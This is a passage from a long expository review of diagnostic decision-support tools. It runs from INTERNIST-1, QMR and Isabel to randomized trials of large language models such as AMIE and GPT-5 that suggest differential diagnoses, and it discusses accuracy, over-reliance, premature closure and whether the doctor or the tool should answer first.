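Here $E$, $F$ and $I$ are the points for evoking strength, frequency and import. $B$ is a bonus for diseases linked to one the program has already diagnosed in the same patient.

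| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evoking strength (points added) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Frequency (points subtracted) | – | 1 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| Import (points subtracted) | – | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

We can use this method to score alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, on a few findings from the lawyer in Al Essa's experiment, who turned out to have cirrhosis. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, chronic alcoholism has an evoking strength of 2, spider-shaped blood vessels 2 and swollen legs 1, which adds 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 points. Fever has a frequency of 4, so if he has no fever, its absence subtracts 15 points. His shrunken testicles are not in the profile, which subtracts another 10 if their import is 3. The total is −1. Cirrhosis would avoid the last penalty because it also explains the shrunken testicles.

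The program only compares diseases with each other, so a score of −1 is not bad in itself. It sets aside diseases that score far below the top one and works out which of the rest compete with it. Two diseases compete if one explains all the patient's findings that the other does. Otherwise the patient might have both.

If the leader has no competitors, or is at least 90 points ahead of them, the program makes the diagnosis. A finding that occurs in only one disease is worth 80 points, so it isn't enough on its own. When the runner-up is 46 to 89 points behind, the program asks about findings that would confirm the leading diagnosis. When two to four diseases are within 45 points of the top, it asks about findings that would separate them. When there are five or more, it asks about findings that are common in those diseases, so that a few negative answers will eliminate some. It rescores after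 each batch of answers. Once it makes a diagnosis, it removes the findings that the diagnosis explains and starts again on the rest. If it runs out of useful questions, it lists the remaining candidates in order of score.

The method has some obvious weaknesses. People with a raised level of one form of bilirubin in their blood usually have bilirubin in their urine too, but the program counts these as separate pieces of evidence, which favours the most common explanation. It also can't withdraw a diagnosis once made, even if later evidence contradicts it.

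Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. They had looked at 42 cases but excluded more than half because a major diagnosis was missing from the program's profiles. The program got 25 of the diagnoses right, the hospital's doctors 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in print 35. The researchers concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

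Among later generators, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1, kept the five-point scales, while Iliad estimated a probability for each disease. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) compared these two with DXplain and Meditel on 105 difficult cases. Each program took findings in its developer's vocabulary and returned a ranked list of diagnoses. None was best on every measure.

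Isabel, a British system first built for paediatrics, lets doctors describe the patient in their own words. It compares their text statistically with written descriptions of more than 5,000 diseases. In its early trials it showed ten suggestions at a time and grouped them by body system instead of ranking them by probability.

### Against the oracle

A doctor using INTERNIST-1 typed in what she knew about a case, and from then on the program decided what to ask and when to announce a diagnosis. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) argued that this over-ambitious model was partly to blame for doctors' reluctance to use diagnostic programs. The criticism carries some weight because Randolph Miller had helped build INTERNIST-1. He is not the Miller who invented Bluster and Prudence.

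A doctor has examined the patient and may know things that the program has no term for, so she has no reason to wait passively for its answer, as if consulting an oracle. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* recounts that Miller and Masarie wanted a more interactive approach that the user controls, and that they redesigned the program this way when they turned it into QMR. QMR could still produce a ranked list, but a doctor could also pick two diseases and have it compare them. That is close to hypothesis-driven support, because the doctor chooses what to compare.

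### What doctors do with the suggestions

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, studied 216 people, split equally among experienced internists, residents and fourth-year medical students. Each person listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases based on real patients, first alone and then with one of two diagnostic programs, QMR or Iliad.

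People listed the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards. They added it in 232 cases, about 20% of those where they had missed it, and dropped it in 117, about 15% of those where they already had it.

The invented example at the start was therefore too favorable to these programs, because its list only adds to what a doctor considers. How much of the loss the programs caused is unclear, because nobody in the study diagnosed the cases twice without one. QMR users improved more than Iliad users, and students improved more than residents and experienced doctors.

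In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) ran a similar experiment with Isabel. The cases, some easy and some difficult, each described a sick child in 150 to 200 words. Two consultant paediatricians decided which diagnoses, tests and treatments a safe plan had to include. Seventy-six people, from medical students to consultants, recorded their plans before and after seeing Isabel's ten suggestions, for a total of 751 case episodes.

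| Clinically important item | Episodes in which people added one | Episodes in which people dropped one |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 94 | 0 |
| Test | 70 | 44 |
| Treatment | 49 | 24 |

On diagnoses, this result is better than Friedman's. People added an important diagnosis in one episode out of eight and never dropped one. Further down, the table shows losses that an evaluation of diagnoses alone would have missed. Isabel suggested diagnoses but not tests, so people presumably dropped tests because the list had changed their view of the case.

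The lists also became less selective. The average list grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and the average number of irrelevant ones rose from 0.7 to 1.4. Students added the most irrelevant diagnoses and consultants the fewest, as expected if knowledge helps people reject bad suggestions. Even after using Isabel, people who finished all 12 of their cases left out at least one important diagnosis in 5.0 of them on average, down from 5.5 before.

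Participants may have improved because of Isabel's suggestions or because they thought about the case again. Ramnarayan and colleagues did not let them reread the case, and found that every important diagnosis they added had been among Isabel's suggestions. This is limited evidence that Isabel caused the improvement, because a diagnosis that someone thought of unaided would probably have been on the list too. In an earlier test, Isabel's suggestions had included the final diagnosis in 95% of cases. Three of the researchers later held stock options in the company that sells Isabel.

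### Pooled results and the problem of the second look

Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016) reviewed 36 articles on these tools in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*. They pooled the studies and found that the right diagnosis appeared somewhere on a tool's list 70% of the time (confidence interval 63% to 77%), a measure they call the retrieval rate.

| Tool | Pooled retrieval rate | Variation between studies beyond chance (I²) |
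|---|---|---|
| Isabel | 89% | 82% |
| Meditel | 81% | 54% |
| DXplain | 68% | 68% |
| QMR | 64% | 87% |
| Iliad | 62% | 99% |

The studies behind this table differed too much for a buyer to use it as a ranking of the tools. For all tools together, I² was 97%, meaning that almost all the variation in the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The cases varied in difficulty, in whether the patients were children or adults, and in whether they were real or invented. Software manufacturers funded several of the studies.

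A longer list of diagnoses is more likely to contain the right one but is harder to use. QMR produced 48.5 diagnoses per case in one study, and Meditel produced more than 40 per case in two studies. The right diagnosis came first on the list in only 23% and 28% of cases in the two studies that reported this.

A high retrieval rate means that the correct diagnosis is usually on the generator's list, but it doesn't show how doctors will use the list. In seven studies that compared generators with people, mostly doctors, the generators did better by 0.12 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant, with an interval from 0.30 worse to 0.53 better. Five other comparisons measured doctors' or students' own accuracy before and after they consulted a generator, and found an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. That improvement was statistically significant and fairly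 consistent across studies, but Riches and colleagues class it as small and doubt that it matters clinically.

Even this small gain may not be due to the generators. In a before-and-after study, everyone gets a second look at the problem, and some of the experiments on reflection suggest that a second look can help on its own. To separate the tool's effect from that of the second look, researchers need a comparison group that also takes a second look, but without the tool.

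*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) had a comparison group. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel, in random order. The 1,204 patients had complaints with many possible causes, such as abdominal pain, fainting or unexplained fever. During the Isabel periods, doctors were supposed to consult it straight after examining the patient, and nurses reminded them if they didn't.

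The researchers counted a bad outcome if, within two weeks, the patient died, needed unplanned care or received a different diagnosis, or if a patient on a ward had to move to intensive care within a day. In each group, 18% of patients had a bad outcome. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.30, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

This is the strongest evidence on generators of this kind, and it is disappointing, but it isn't final. The outcome was an imprecise measure of diagnosis, since a closer review found a missed diagnostic opportunity in only 54% of the bad outcomes it sampled. Changed diagnoses, a more direct measure, were somewhat rarer with Isabel (7% against 9%), but that difference could be due to chance. Every resident discussed each case with a senior doctor, who might have supplied any missing hypotheses anyway.

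Hautz and colleagues suggest why the gains in earlier studies did not carry over. A written case gives the doctor all the relevant findings at once, so only her reasoning can go wrong. In a real emergency department, she has to collect the findings herself while looking after several patients and coping with interruptions. If she never asks about a symptom, she can't type it into Isabel.

### Why doctors seldom use them

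Doctors in the Swiss trial used Isabel because someone was supervising them, and few use it on their own. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006) reports a five-month study in which junior doctors at four English paediatric units could use Isabel whenever they felt unsure. The units saw 8,995 children in that time, and the researchers recorded 177 consultations of Isabel, or about 2%.

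The doctors wanted help more often than that figure shows. They tried to open Isabel 595 times, but there were too few computers, the internet was slow, and some didn't have the passwords. The trial version also required them to type in their own diagnoses and plans first, which many found cumbersome.

When they did get through, Isabel seems to have helped. The researchers could check 104 of the consultations against medical records. The doctors had left out an important diagnosis in 47 of these cases before using Isabel, and in 34 afterwards. In five more cases, the missing diagnosis was on Isabel's list and the doctor ignored it, which is an omission error. But only three of the 104 children had a final diagnosis that the doctor first considered because of Isabel.

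Better computers would not have been enough. A large general practice in Greater Manchester later gave its 19 clinicians free access to Isabel, along with training, fortnightly reminders and a senior colleague to promote it. They ran 18 searches in six months. Some said they had forgotten about it, and others preferred to ask a colleague or use a website they already knew.

A tool that doctors must choose to open depends on their knowing when they need it, and they are not good at this. In the simulated cases, people left out important diagnoses slightly more often when the case was easy, which is when they would be least likely to look for help. The junior doctors' ratings of how useful Isabel had been were also only weakly related to how much their diagnoses had improved (a correlation of 0.28). If doctors can't tell when a generator has helped them, they are unlikely to learn when to use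 it.

Diagnosis generators also take work to use. INTERNIST-1 recognised about 3,550 findings, and the user had to describe the patient in exactly those terms. Riches and colleagues report times of 22 minutes per case for Meditel, 30 for DXplain and up to four hours for QMR. Isabel took between one and six minutes, which is still long for a doctor with many patients waiting. The result depends partly on who enters the information. When two physicians entered information from the same 154 patients' charts into QMR, one obtained the right diagnosis in 62 cases and the other in 56.

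*Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* (Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues, 2022) tested whether doctors would use a diagnosis generator if someone else did the typing. At a busy Canadian hospital, a researcher entered the triage nurse's notes into Isabel and gave the resulting list to the emergency physician before she saw each patient. The researchers then interviewed 13 physicians, who typically assessed 12 to 15 patients an hour.

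Most were unimpressed. They judged Isabel by its least plausible suggestions. One physician complained that it had suggested a lack of blood flow to the bowel in a 25-year-old with stomach pain, when anyone that ill would have been in the resuscitation area and not at triage. They also assumed that the most likely diagnoses came first and lost confidence when the order looked wrong. Some worried that seeing a list before the patient would bias them, while others thought it would prevent bias. (Kostopoulou and Sibbald have tested early and late suggestions in separate trials.)

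All 13 physicians made comments that the researchers grouped under "Who benefits? Not me." They could see how Isabel might help students or less experienced colleagues, but found it hard to imagine making a mistake that it would catch. Failing to think of a diagnosis is unusually hard to notice in oneself, because it feels the same as having thought of everything.

The physicians were also unanimous that Isabel's list should stay out of the patient's record. If a patient came to harm from a disease that was on the list, a lawyer could ask why the doctor had dismissed it. This is a reasonable fear, but without the list, an auditor who later reviews a missed diagnosis would not know whether Isabel's list had omitted it or the doctor had seen it and dismissed it.

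## Letting a language model write the list

The older diagnosis generators made doctors do a lot of work before producing a list. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, removes much of that work, because the doctor can paste in the notes she has already written. It also isn't limited to a fixed set of diseases and will write a list for any case. INTERNIST-1 could suggest only diseases that its builders had profiled, and Isabel compared the doctor's text with a stock of disease descriptions.

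Language models can also write better lists than older diagnostic tools. *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook* (Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a comparison on 60 short cases, mostly of rare rheumatic diseases. Four general-purpose language models proposed the exact diagnosis in 35% of cases, and three older diagnostic tools did so in 8.9%. The language models took about 20 seconds per case, and the older tools took more than three minutes.

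A doctor can also ask follow-up questions, such as which findings argue against a dissection. If she names the diagnoses herself, this is close to hypothesis-driven support. But her questions also influence the answers. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with doctors who had used a model this way. Several had noticed that their follow-up questions could lead it to conclusions that the evidence didn't support. A doctor who is anchored on a heart problem will probably ask about the heart, and she and the model may never discuss the aorta.

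A language model's errors are also harder to spot. The emergency physicians who tried Isabel could see at once when a suggestion made no sense for a 25-year-old with stomach pain. But a language model can invent a fact, such as a potassium level, and put it in a well-written paragraph where it looks just like a real one. In a pilot study, McDuff and colleagues found that doctors might ask about test results that the case didn't include, and that the model might then make them up, so they warned participants in the main trial not to ask about anything outside the case.

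### A trial with 302 published cases

The model in that trial was AMIE, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with further training on medical questions, conversations and records. The 302 cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series that presents real patients as diagnostic puzzles. Two of twenty experienced internists read each case, and both first listed three to ten diagnoses without help. Both could then use search engines and other references to revise their lists. One of the two, chosen at random, could also use AMIE and rarely used anything else. A specialist who had read the full case then judged the lists without knowing what help each doctor had had. Because both doctors got a second look at the case, the comparison separates AMIE's effect from that of simply looking again.

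*Top-n accuracy* is the share of cases in which the correct answer is among the first n entries of a list. The last column of the table is top-1 accuracy divided by top-10 accuracy, which shows how often the correct diagnosis came first when it was in the top 10.

| Who wrote the list | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy | Ranked first, if listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% | 47% |
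| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.4% | 55% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% | 49% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 49% |

With AMIE, doctors added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. These counts imply that the AMIE group started lower, with the right diagnosis on 31% of its first lists compared with 36% in the search group. If that difference was due to chance, the final gap of about seven percentage points probably understates how much AMIE helped. But the doctors in the AMIE group may have tried less hard on their first lists because they knew they would get to use AMIE afterward.

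The lists grew from an average of 6.4 diagnoses to 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE. The extra entries were mostly sensible. The specialists judged that significantly more of the AMIE group's lists included every reasonable candidate, and they rated that group's lists more appropriate overall (4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.80 for search). Isabel's users, by contrast, had doubled their number of irrelevant diagnoses. Using AMIE took a little over seven minutes per case, no longer than searching.

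If we treat the written list as the set of diagnoses the doctor considered, top-10 accuracy measures the first factor in the earlier formula and the last column measures the second. With AMIE, the right diagnosis appeared on 22 more lists than with search, but it ranked first on only about three more. So nearly all of AMIE's advantage came from widening the list.

Search raised the share of successful lists with the right diagnosis on top, but AMIE didn't. One possible reason is that looking up a disease helps a doctor judge whether it fits, and the AMIE group used other resources in less than 5% of tasks. Another is that the diagnoses only AMIE suggested were harder to recognise. AMIE itself put the right diagnosis first on only about half of its successful lists. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of records for poisoned patients, describes the same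 pattern in GPT-5.1, a much newer model.

A diagnosis in fourth place can still be useful. These doctors saw only the information from the patient's admission, and in a hospital they would order tests next. A doctor who lists aortic dissection fourth can still order the scan that would show it.

AMIE may have seen some of the published cases during its training. The researchers separately analysed 56 cases that did not overlap with its training text, and the doctors' top-10 accuracy on these was 52.3% with AMIE and 46.2% with search, so memorised cases don't explain the result. The puzzle format is a more serious limitation, because someone had already examined each patient, picked out the relevant findings and written them up, and the text was loaded into the interface before the doctor began.

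### Four more trials

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without the model, which was available through the ordinary ChatGPT service. Both groups could consult their usual references and had an hour for up to six cases, which came from the same set of 105 as the 1994 comparison of four diagnosis generators. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the whole answer.

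Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, although that figure comes from only three runs through the six cases. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several rounds, while the doctors had to write theirs on the spot. Of the 50 doctors, 14 had used a language model at most once before.

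A tool can also work without being asked. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to the consultation and displays possible diagnoses, each with a short reason, along with questions the doctor might ask. It used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a search of clinical guidelines. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations on difficult cases, with patients played by another AI. Whether the doctor saw the assistant was randomized for each consultation. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations.

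The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, top-3 accuracy was 62.3% without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Top-1 accuracy rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

Cusacovich and colleagues also checked how often doctors' first diagnoses matched the assistant's leading suggestion when it was wrong. When doctors could see the suggestion, they made the same error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the assistant ran unseen, they still made the same error in 19 of 47 (40%). Some cases evidently mislead both doctors and models, so a matching error doesn't always mean that the doctor deferred to the assistant. The adjusted difference between the two groups was 17 points and could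 be due to chance. Experiments that supply wrong answers on purpose, such as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), test deference more directly.

Doctors can also become faster without becoming more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Knitza and colleagues gave 82 doctors, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, three published cases of rheumatic disease. The doctors without Prof. Valmed could use anything except language models, according to the trial's registration, Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

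Doctors who used Prof. Valmed put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, and doctors without it did so in 35.0%. Top-3 accuracy was 49.2% with the tool and 39.2% without it, not a significant difference. But the doctors with the tool took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. Their average confidence was 57%, far above their accuracy.

The tool alone scored 33.3% for top-1 accuracy and 47.6% for top-3, almost the same as the doctors who used it. We would expect this if many of the doctors copied its answers, and the study's exploratory analyses also suggested substantial over-reliance. But similar averages don't prove copying, and with only three cases, the results depend heavily on how well the tool performs on those three diseases.

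The largest gain came from a newer model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on complex kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. Their top-3 accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

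The AI group's first answers had a top-3 accuracy of 25.4%, compared with 37.2% for the other group. As in McDuff's trial, people may put less effort into their first attempt when they know help is coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group, which may partly reflect a weak start.

### Reasons for the different results

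| Trial | Model | What the comparison group could use | Measure | Comparison group | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE (PaLM 2) | Search and references | Top-10 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Usual references | Reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Nothing | Top-3 | 62.3% | 74.6% | No clear difference from doctors |
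| MedPage Today on Prof. Valmed | Not named | Anything but language models | Top-3 | 39.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Nothing | Top-3 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The two clearest gains in top-3 accuracy came from trials in which the comparison group had nothing to consult. Doctors at work can look things up or ask a colleague, so a hospital should expect smaller gains than in these trials. Trials that included a group that used search are closer to the choice a hospital faces.

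The interface probably mattered as well. Doctors in McDuff's study opened a window that already contained the case and a suggested first question, which asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. The assistant in Madrid displayed its suggestions automatically, and Bentegeac's participants all saw the same prepared answer. Doctors in Goh's study had an empty chat box and had to decide what to ask. With an empty box, a doctor could use the chatbot just to check one fact about her favoured diagnosis, which would not widen her hypotheses.

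Difficult cases leave more room for improvement. McDuff's doctors had the right diagnosis on only a third of their first lists, while Goh's comparison group already scored 74%. In Madrid, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. Those figures exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers defined difficulty by how badly the unassisted doctors had done. A case those doctors missed through bad luck would count as hard, and the tool would then seem to have helped more than it did.

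What a trial can detect also depends on its outcome measure. Top-10 accuracy rewards a doctor for every extra plausible diagnosis, so it suits a tool meant to widen her hypotheses. Goh's score gave much of its credit for explaining diagnoses and covered only three, so it would not have shown whether GPT-4 prompted a doctor to consider a fourth. Goh and colleagues found that final diagnoses were at least partly correct somewhat more often with GPT-4 (odds ratio 1.9), but the confidence interval, 0.9 to 4.0, is consistent with no effect.

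All the named models are old by the standards of December 2026. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 date from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. The newest, GPT-5, was released in August 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. The accounts of the trial don't name the model underlying Prof. Valmed, so the best guide is a direct comparison with other tools. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) compares the three on the 60 cases that Benavent and colleagues discuss. Top-5 accuracy was 51.7% for Prof. Valmed, 58.3% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 56.7% for OpenEvidence, a free medical tool. No two tools differed significantly in how often they put the exact diagnosis first.

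A newer model does not always write a better list. The older GPT-4o reached 60.0% on the same cases and put the exact diagnosis first in 40.0% of them, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking. Today's models are probably better than GPT-5 at diagnosis in general, but a buyer would still need to test the version on offer.

### When the model alone scores higher

AMIE, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all did better alone than the doctors who used them. Bentegeac and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on how this happens. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong, so more than half of the time they failed to take up a correct suggestion (an omission error). Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion (a commission error). However, GPT-5 was usually right, so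 there were few chances for commission errors.

These doctors would have scored higher if they had copied GPT-5, so the argument for deference that Lange describes holds on these cases. But Bentegeac and colleagues point out that their cases contained selected information leading to a single diagnosis, whereas real records are fragmentary and full of irrelevant details. A high score on written cases therefore doesn't show that the model would diagnose real patients better than doctors do.

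The model alone does not always do better than people. In Madrid, neither the assisted nor the unassisted doctors differed clearly from the assistant working alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found that students with a language model outscored both the comparison group and the model alone. Everett and colleagues found in a 2026 trial that the gap also depends on whether the doctor or the model answers first.

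McDuff and colleagues think their doctors stayed anchored on the lists they had first written on their own. They also point out that AMIE didn't show confidence levels for its suggestions, so the doctors had little basis for deciding which ones to take seriously.

### Whether models close too early

A language model can widen a doctor's hypotheses only if it considers several itself. Rao, Esmail and colleagues' *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases that revealed information in stages. Every model failed more than 80% of the time on questions about the differential diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Failure rates on the final diagnosis were below 40%. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models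 settle on single answers too soon.

The failure rates don't establish that. Each question about the differential had several correct options, and a model failed if it left one out or included an incorrect one. A model that named five of six correct diseases therefore failed, as did one that named all six and added an incorrect seventh, which is the opposite of premature closure. In the researchers' regression of accuracy on question type, differentials scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnoses, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rates suggest. The researchers had also left the models' optional reasoning settings off.

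A July 2026 test supports the same conclusion using a different method. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 complex blood cancer cases. The models had to request each test result over three rounds. All 32 did worst on differential reasoning, with an average score of 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. They also obtained less of the available information in the last round, 26% compared with about 57% in the first two rounds.

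About two thirds of the first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right were never fully corrected. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring, but later rounds also required more detail, such as the exact genetic subtype, so a model could name the right disease and still lose marks. The better models recovered well. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, corrected seven of its eight early errors.

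*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. The models were told they could decline to answer. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-5.4 still chose an answer 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 81% of the time. Instructions that stressed caution lowered these rates to 42% and 65%.

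Handler and colleagues use "premature closure" for any answer given when the model should have asked for more information, declined or sent the patient to a doctor. This use of the term differs from ceasing to consider alternatives. In one of their examples, a patient says their hands shake but gives few other details, and Grok 3 replies with a detailed differential diagnosis. The researchers count this as a failure because the patient needs an examination. The same reply would have suited a doctor who had asked for possible diagnoses.

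Models might answer too early because they are overconfident or because they are in the habit of answering. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates these causes and points out that a model can give a diagnosis even when its confidence is low. An overconfident model needs better calibration, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, while one that answers out of habit needs training in when to wait or ask. If a model favours common diseases over other plausible ones, it needs to cover more of the possibilities.

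Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, found evidence that a habit of answering early is a large part of the problem. They gave 11 models 1,035 cases piece by piece. When the models saw the question at the start, with instructions to wait until they had enough information, they gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two pieces. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time. When the researchers held the question back until the end, the model was right 95.0% of the time, about as often as when it saw the whole case at once.

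GPT-5-mini also reached 94.8% when it answered early but could revise as more information arrived. The questions were multiple choice, so they test whether a model picks the right disease, but not whether it would have listed it without being given options. Still, the results suggest an easy precaution for anyone building a list-writing tool: collect the findings before asking for the list. If the tool has to show a list during the consultation, as the assistant in Madrid does, it should write a new one whenever important findings come in.

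## Choosing whether the person or the AI answers first

An AI's list of possible diagnoses should be better informed if it is written after the doctor has gathered all the findings, but by then she has usually settled on a diagnosis, and her early guesses have already influenced what she asked. If a list at the start reminds her of aortic dissection, she can ask whether the patient's chest pain has spread to his back.

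If she sees the list at the end instead, she has already given her own answer. Psychologists study advice this way. In the *judge-advisor system*, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applies to AI, a person answers, receives advice and answers again. The difference between her two answers shows how much she relied on the advice. When the advice comes first, nobody can tell what she would have said without it.

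### Trials of early and late lists

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) compared the two timings in a study of 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. For example, a woman with ovarian cancer seemed to have irritable bowel syndrome. The GPs read a short introduction, then asked for whatever history, examination findings and test results they wanted. A researcher on the phone gave them the answers one at a time.

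A third of the GPs worked unaided. Another third saw a list of possible diagnoses before they asked any questions. The list averaged 17 entries, in random order, and stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds. The researchers produced it by entering the patient's background and complaint into DXplain, and two GPs checked it. The remaining GPs first submitted a diagnosis and a plan, and then saw only the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their answers.

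The GPs were right in 63% of cases without a list, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early list was significantly better than no list (odds ratio 1.31, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). This doesn't establish that the early list is better than the late one, because the researchers report no direct comparison of the two and the groups' confidence intervals overlap (66% to 73% and 62% to 70%).

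GPs with the early list did not ask noticeably more questions or take longer. They may have asked different questions, or interpreted the same answers differently. The early list also had two advantages that a real one might lack. The GPs had to confirm they had read it, and it always included the right diagnosis.

The same group then built an early list into the record software that GPs already used. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 London GPs each saw 12 actors playing patients, six without the list and then, typically a week later, six with it. The list appeared as soon as the GP entered the patient's complaint, and its order changed as she recorded symptoms. The GPs' working diagnosis was right in 49.5% of consultations without the list and 58.3% with it. Consultations took about as long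 with the list, and the actors were equally satisfied.

Because the list always came in the second session, practice may explain some of this gain. Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that it doesn't, since accuracy did not rise significantly within either session. But in their estimates, the odds of a correct diagnosis still grew by at least 10% from each patient to the next. If that trend were real and lasted from one session to the other, it could account for the whole improvement. The study also didn't test showing the list late, so it can't show which timing is better.

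In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021), Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues found that Isabel helped both before and after people read the full case. They gave 190 medical students, residents and practising doctors in Canada 16 of the written cases from Friedman's study. Participants first read one line of a case, such as that a 32-year-old man had double vision and difficulty swallowing, and listed possible diagnoses. Half then used Isabel before reading the rest of the case, and the other half used it afterwards. The table shows how often the right diagnosis was somewhere on their lists.

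| Group | First list | Second list | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel early | 12% | 19% (after Isabel) | 25% (after the full case) |
| Isabel late | 11% | 21% (after the full case) | 30% (after Isabel) |

The late group finished five percentage points ahead (confidence interval 1 to 8). Early use of Isabel had added more diagnoses, 2.3 on average compared with 0.9, but those diagnoses were based on little information. Some of the early gain was also temporary. The late group reached 21% by reading the full case without Isabel, only about four points below the early group's 25%. Doctors in the late group had evidently thought of some of the same diagnoses once they knew more about the patient.

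The late group's gain is probably an overestimate, because no group looked at the full case again without Isabel. ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, the trial's public registration, predicted the largest improvements from early use, but the published paper says the researchers expected greater accuracy from late use. The late-use advantage contradicts the registered prediction, so it needs to be replicated before designers rely on it.

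Sibbald and colleagues suggest that a late list helped their participants more than it helped the English GPs because their participants were revising a list of possible diagnoses, while the GPs had to replace a diagnosis they had already submitted. A doctor can add aortic dissection to a list without giving up on a heart attack. If this explanation is right, a tool that comes second should ask the doctor beforehand for several possibilities instead of one. But the studies also measured different things. The GPs had to choose the right diagnosis, while the Canadian participants only had to include it in their list, so the Canadian result concerns the range of diagnoses they considered, not their choice among them.

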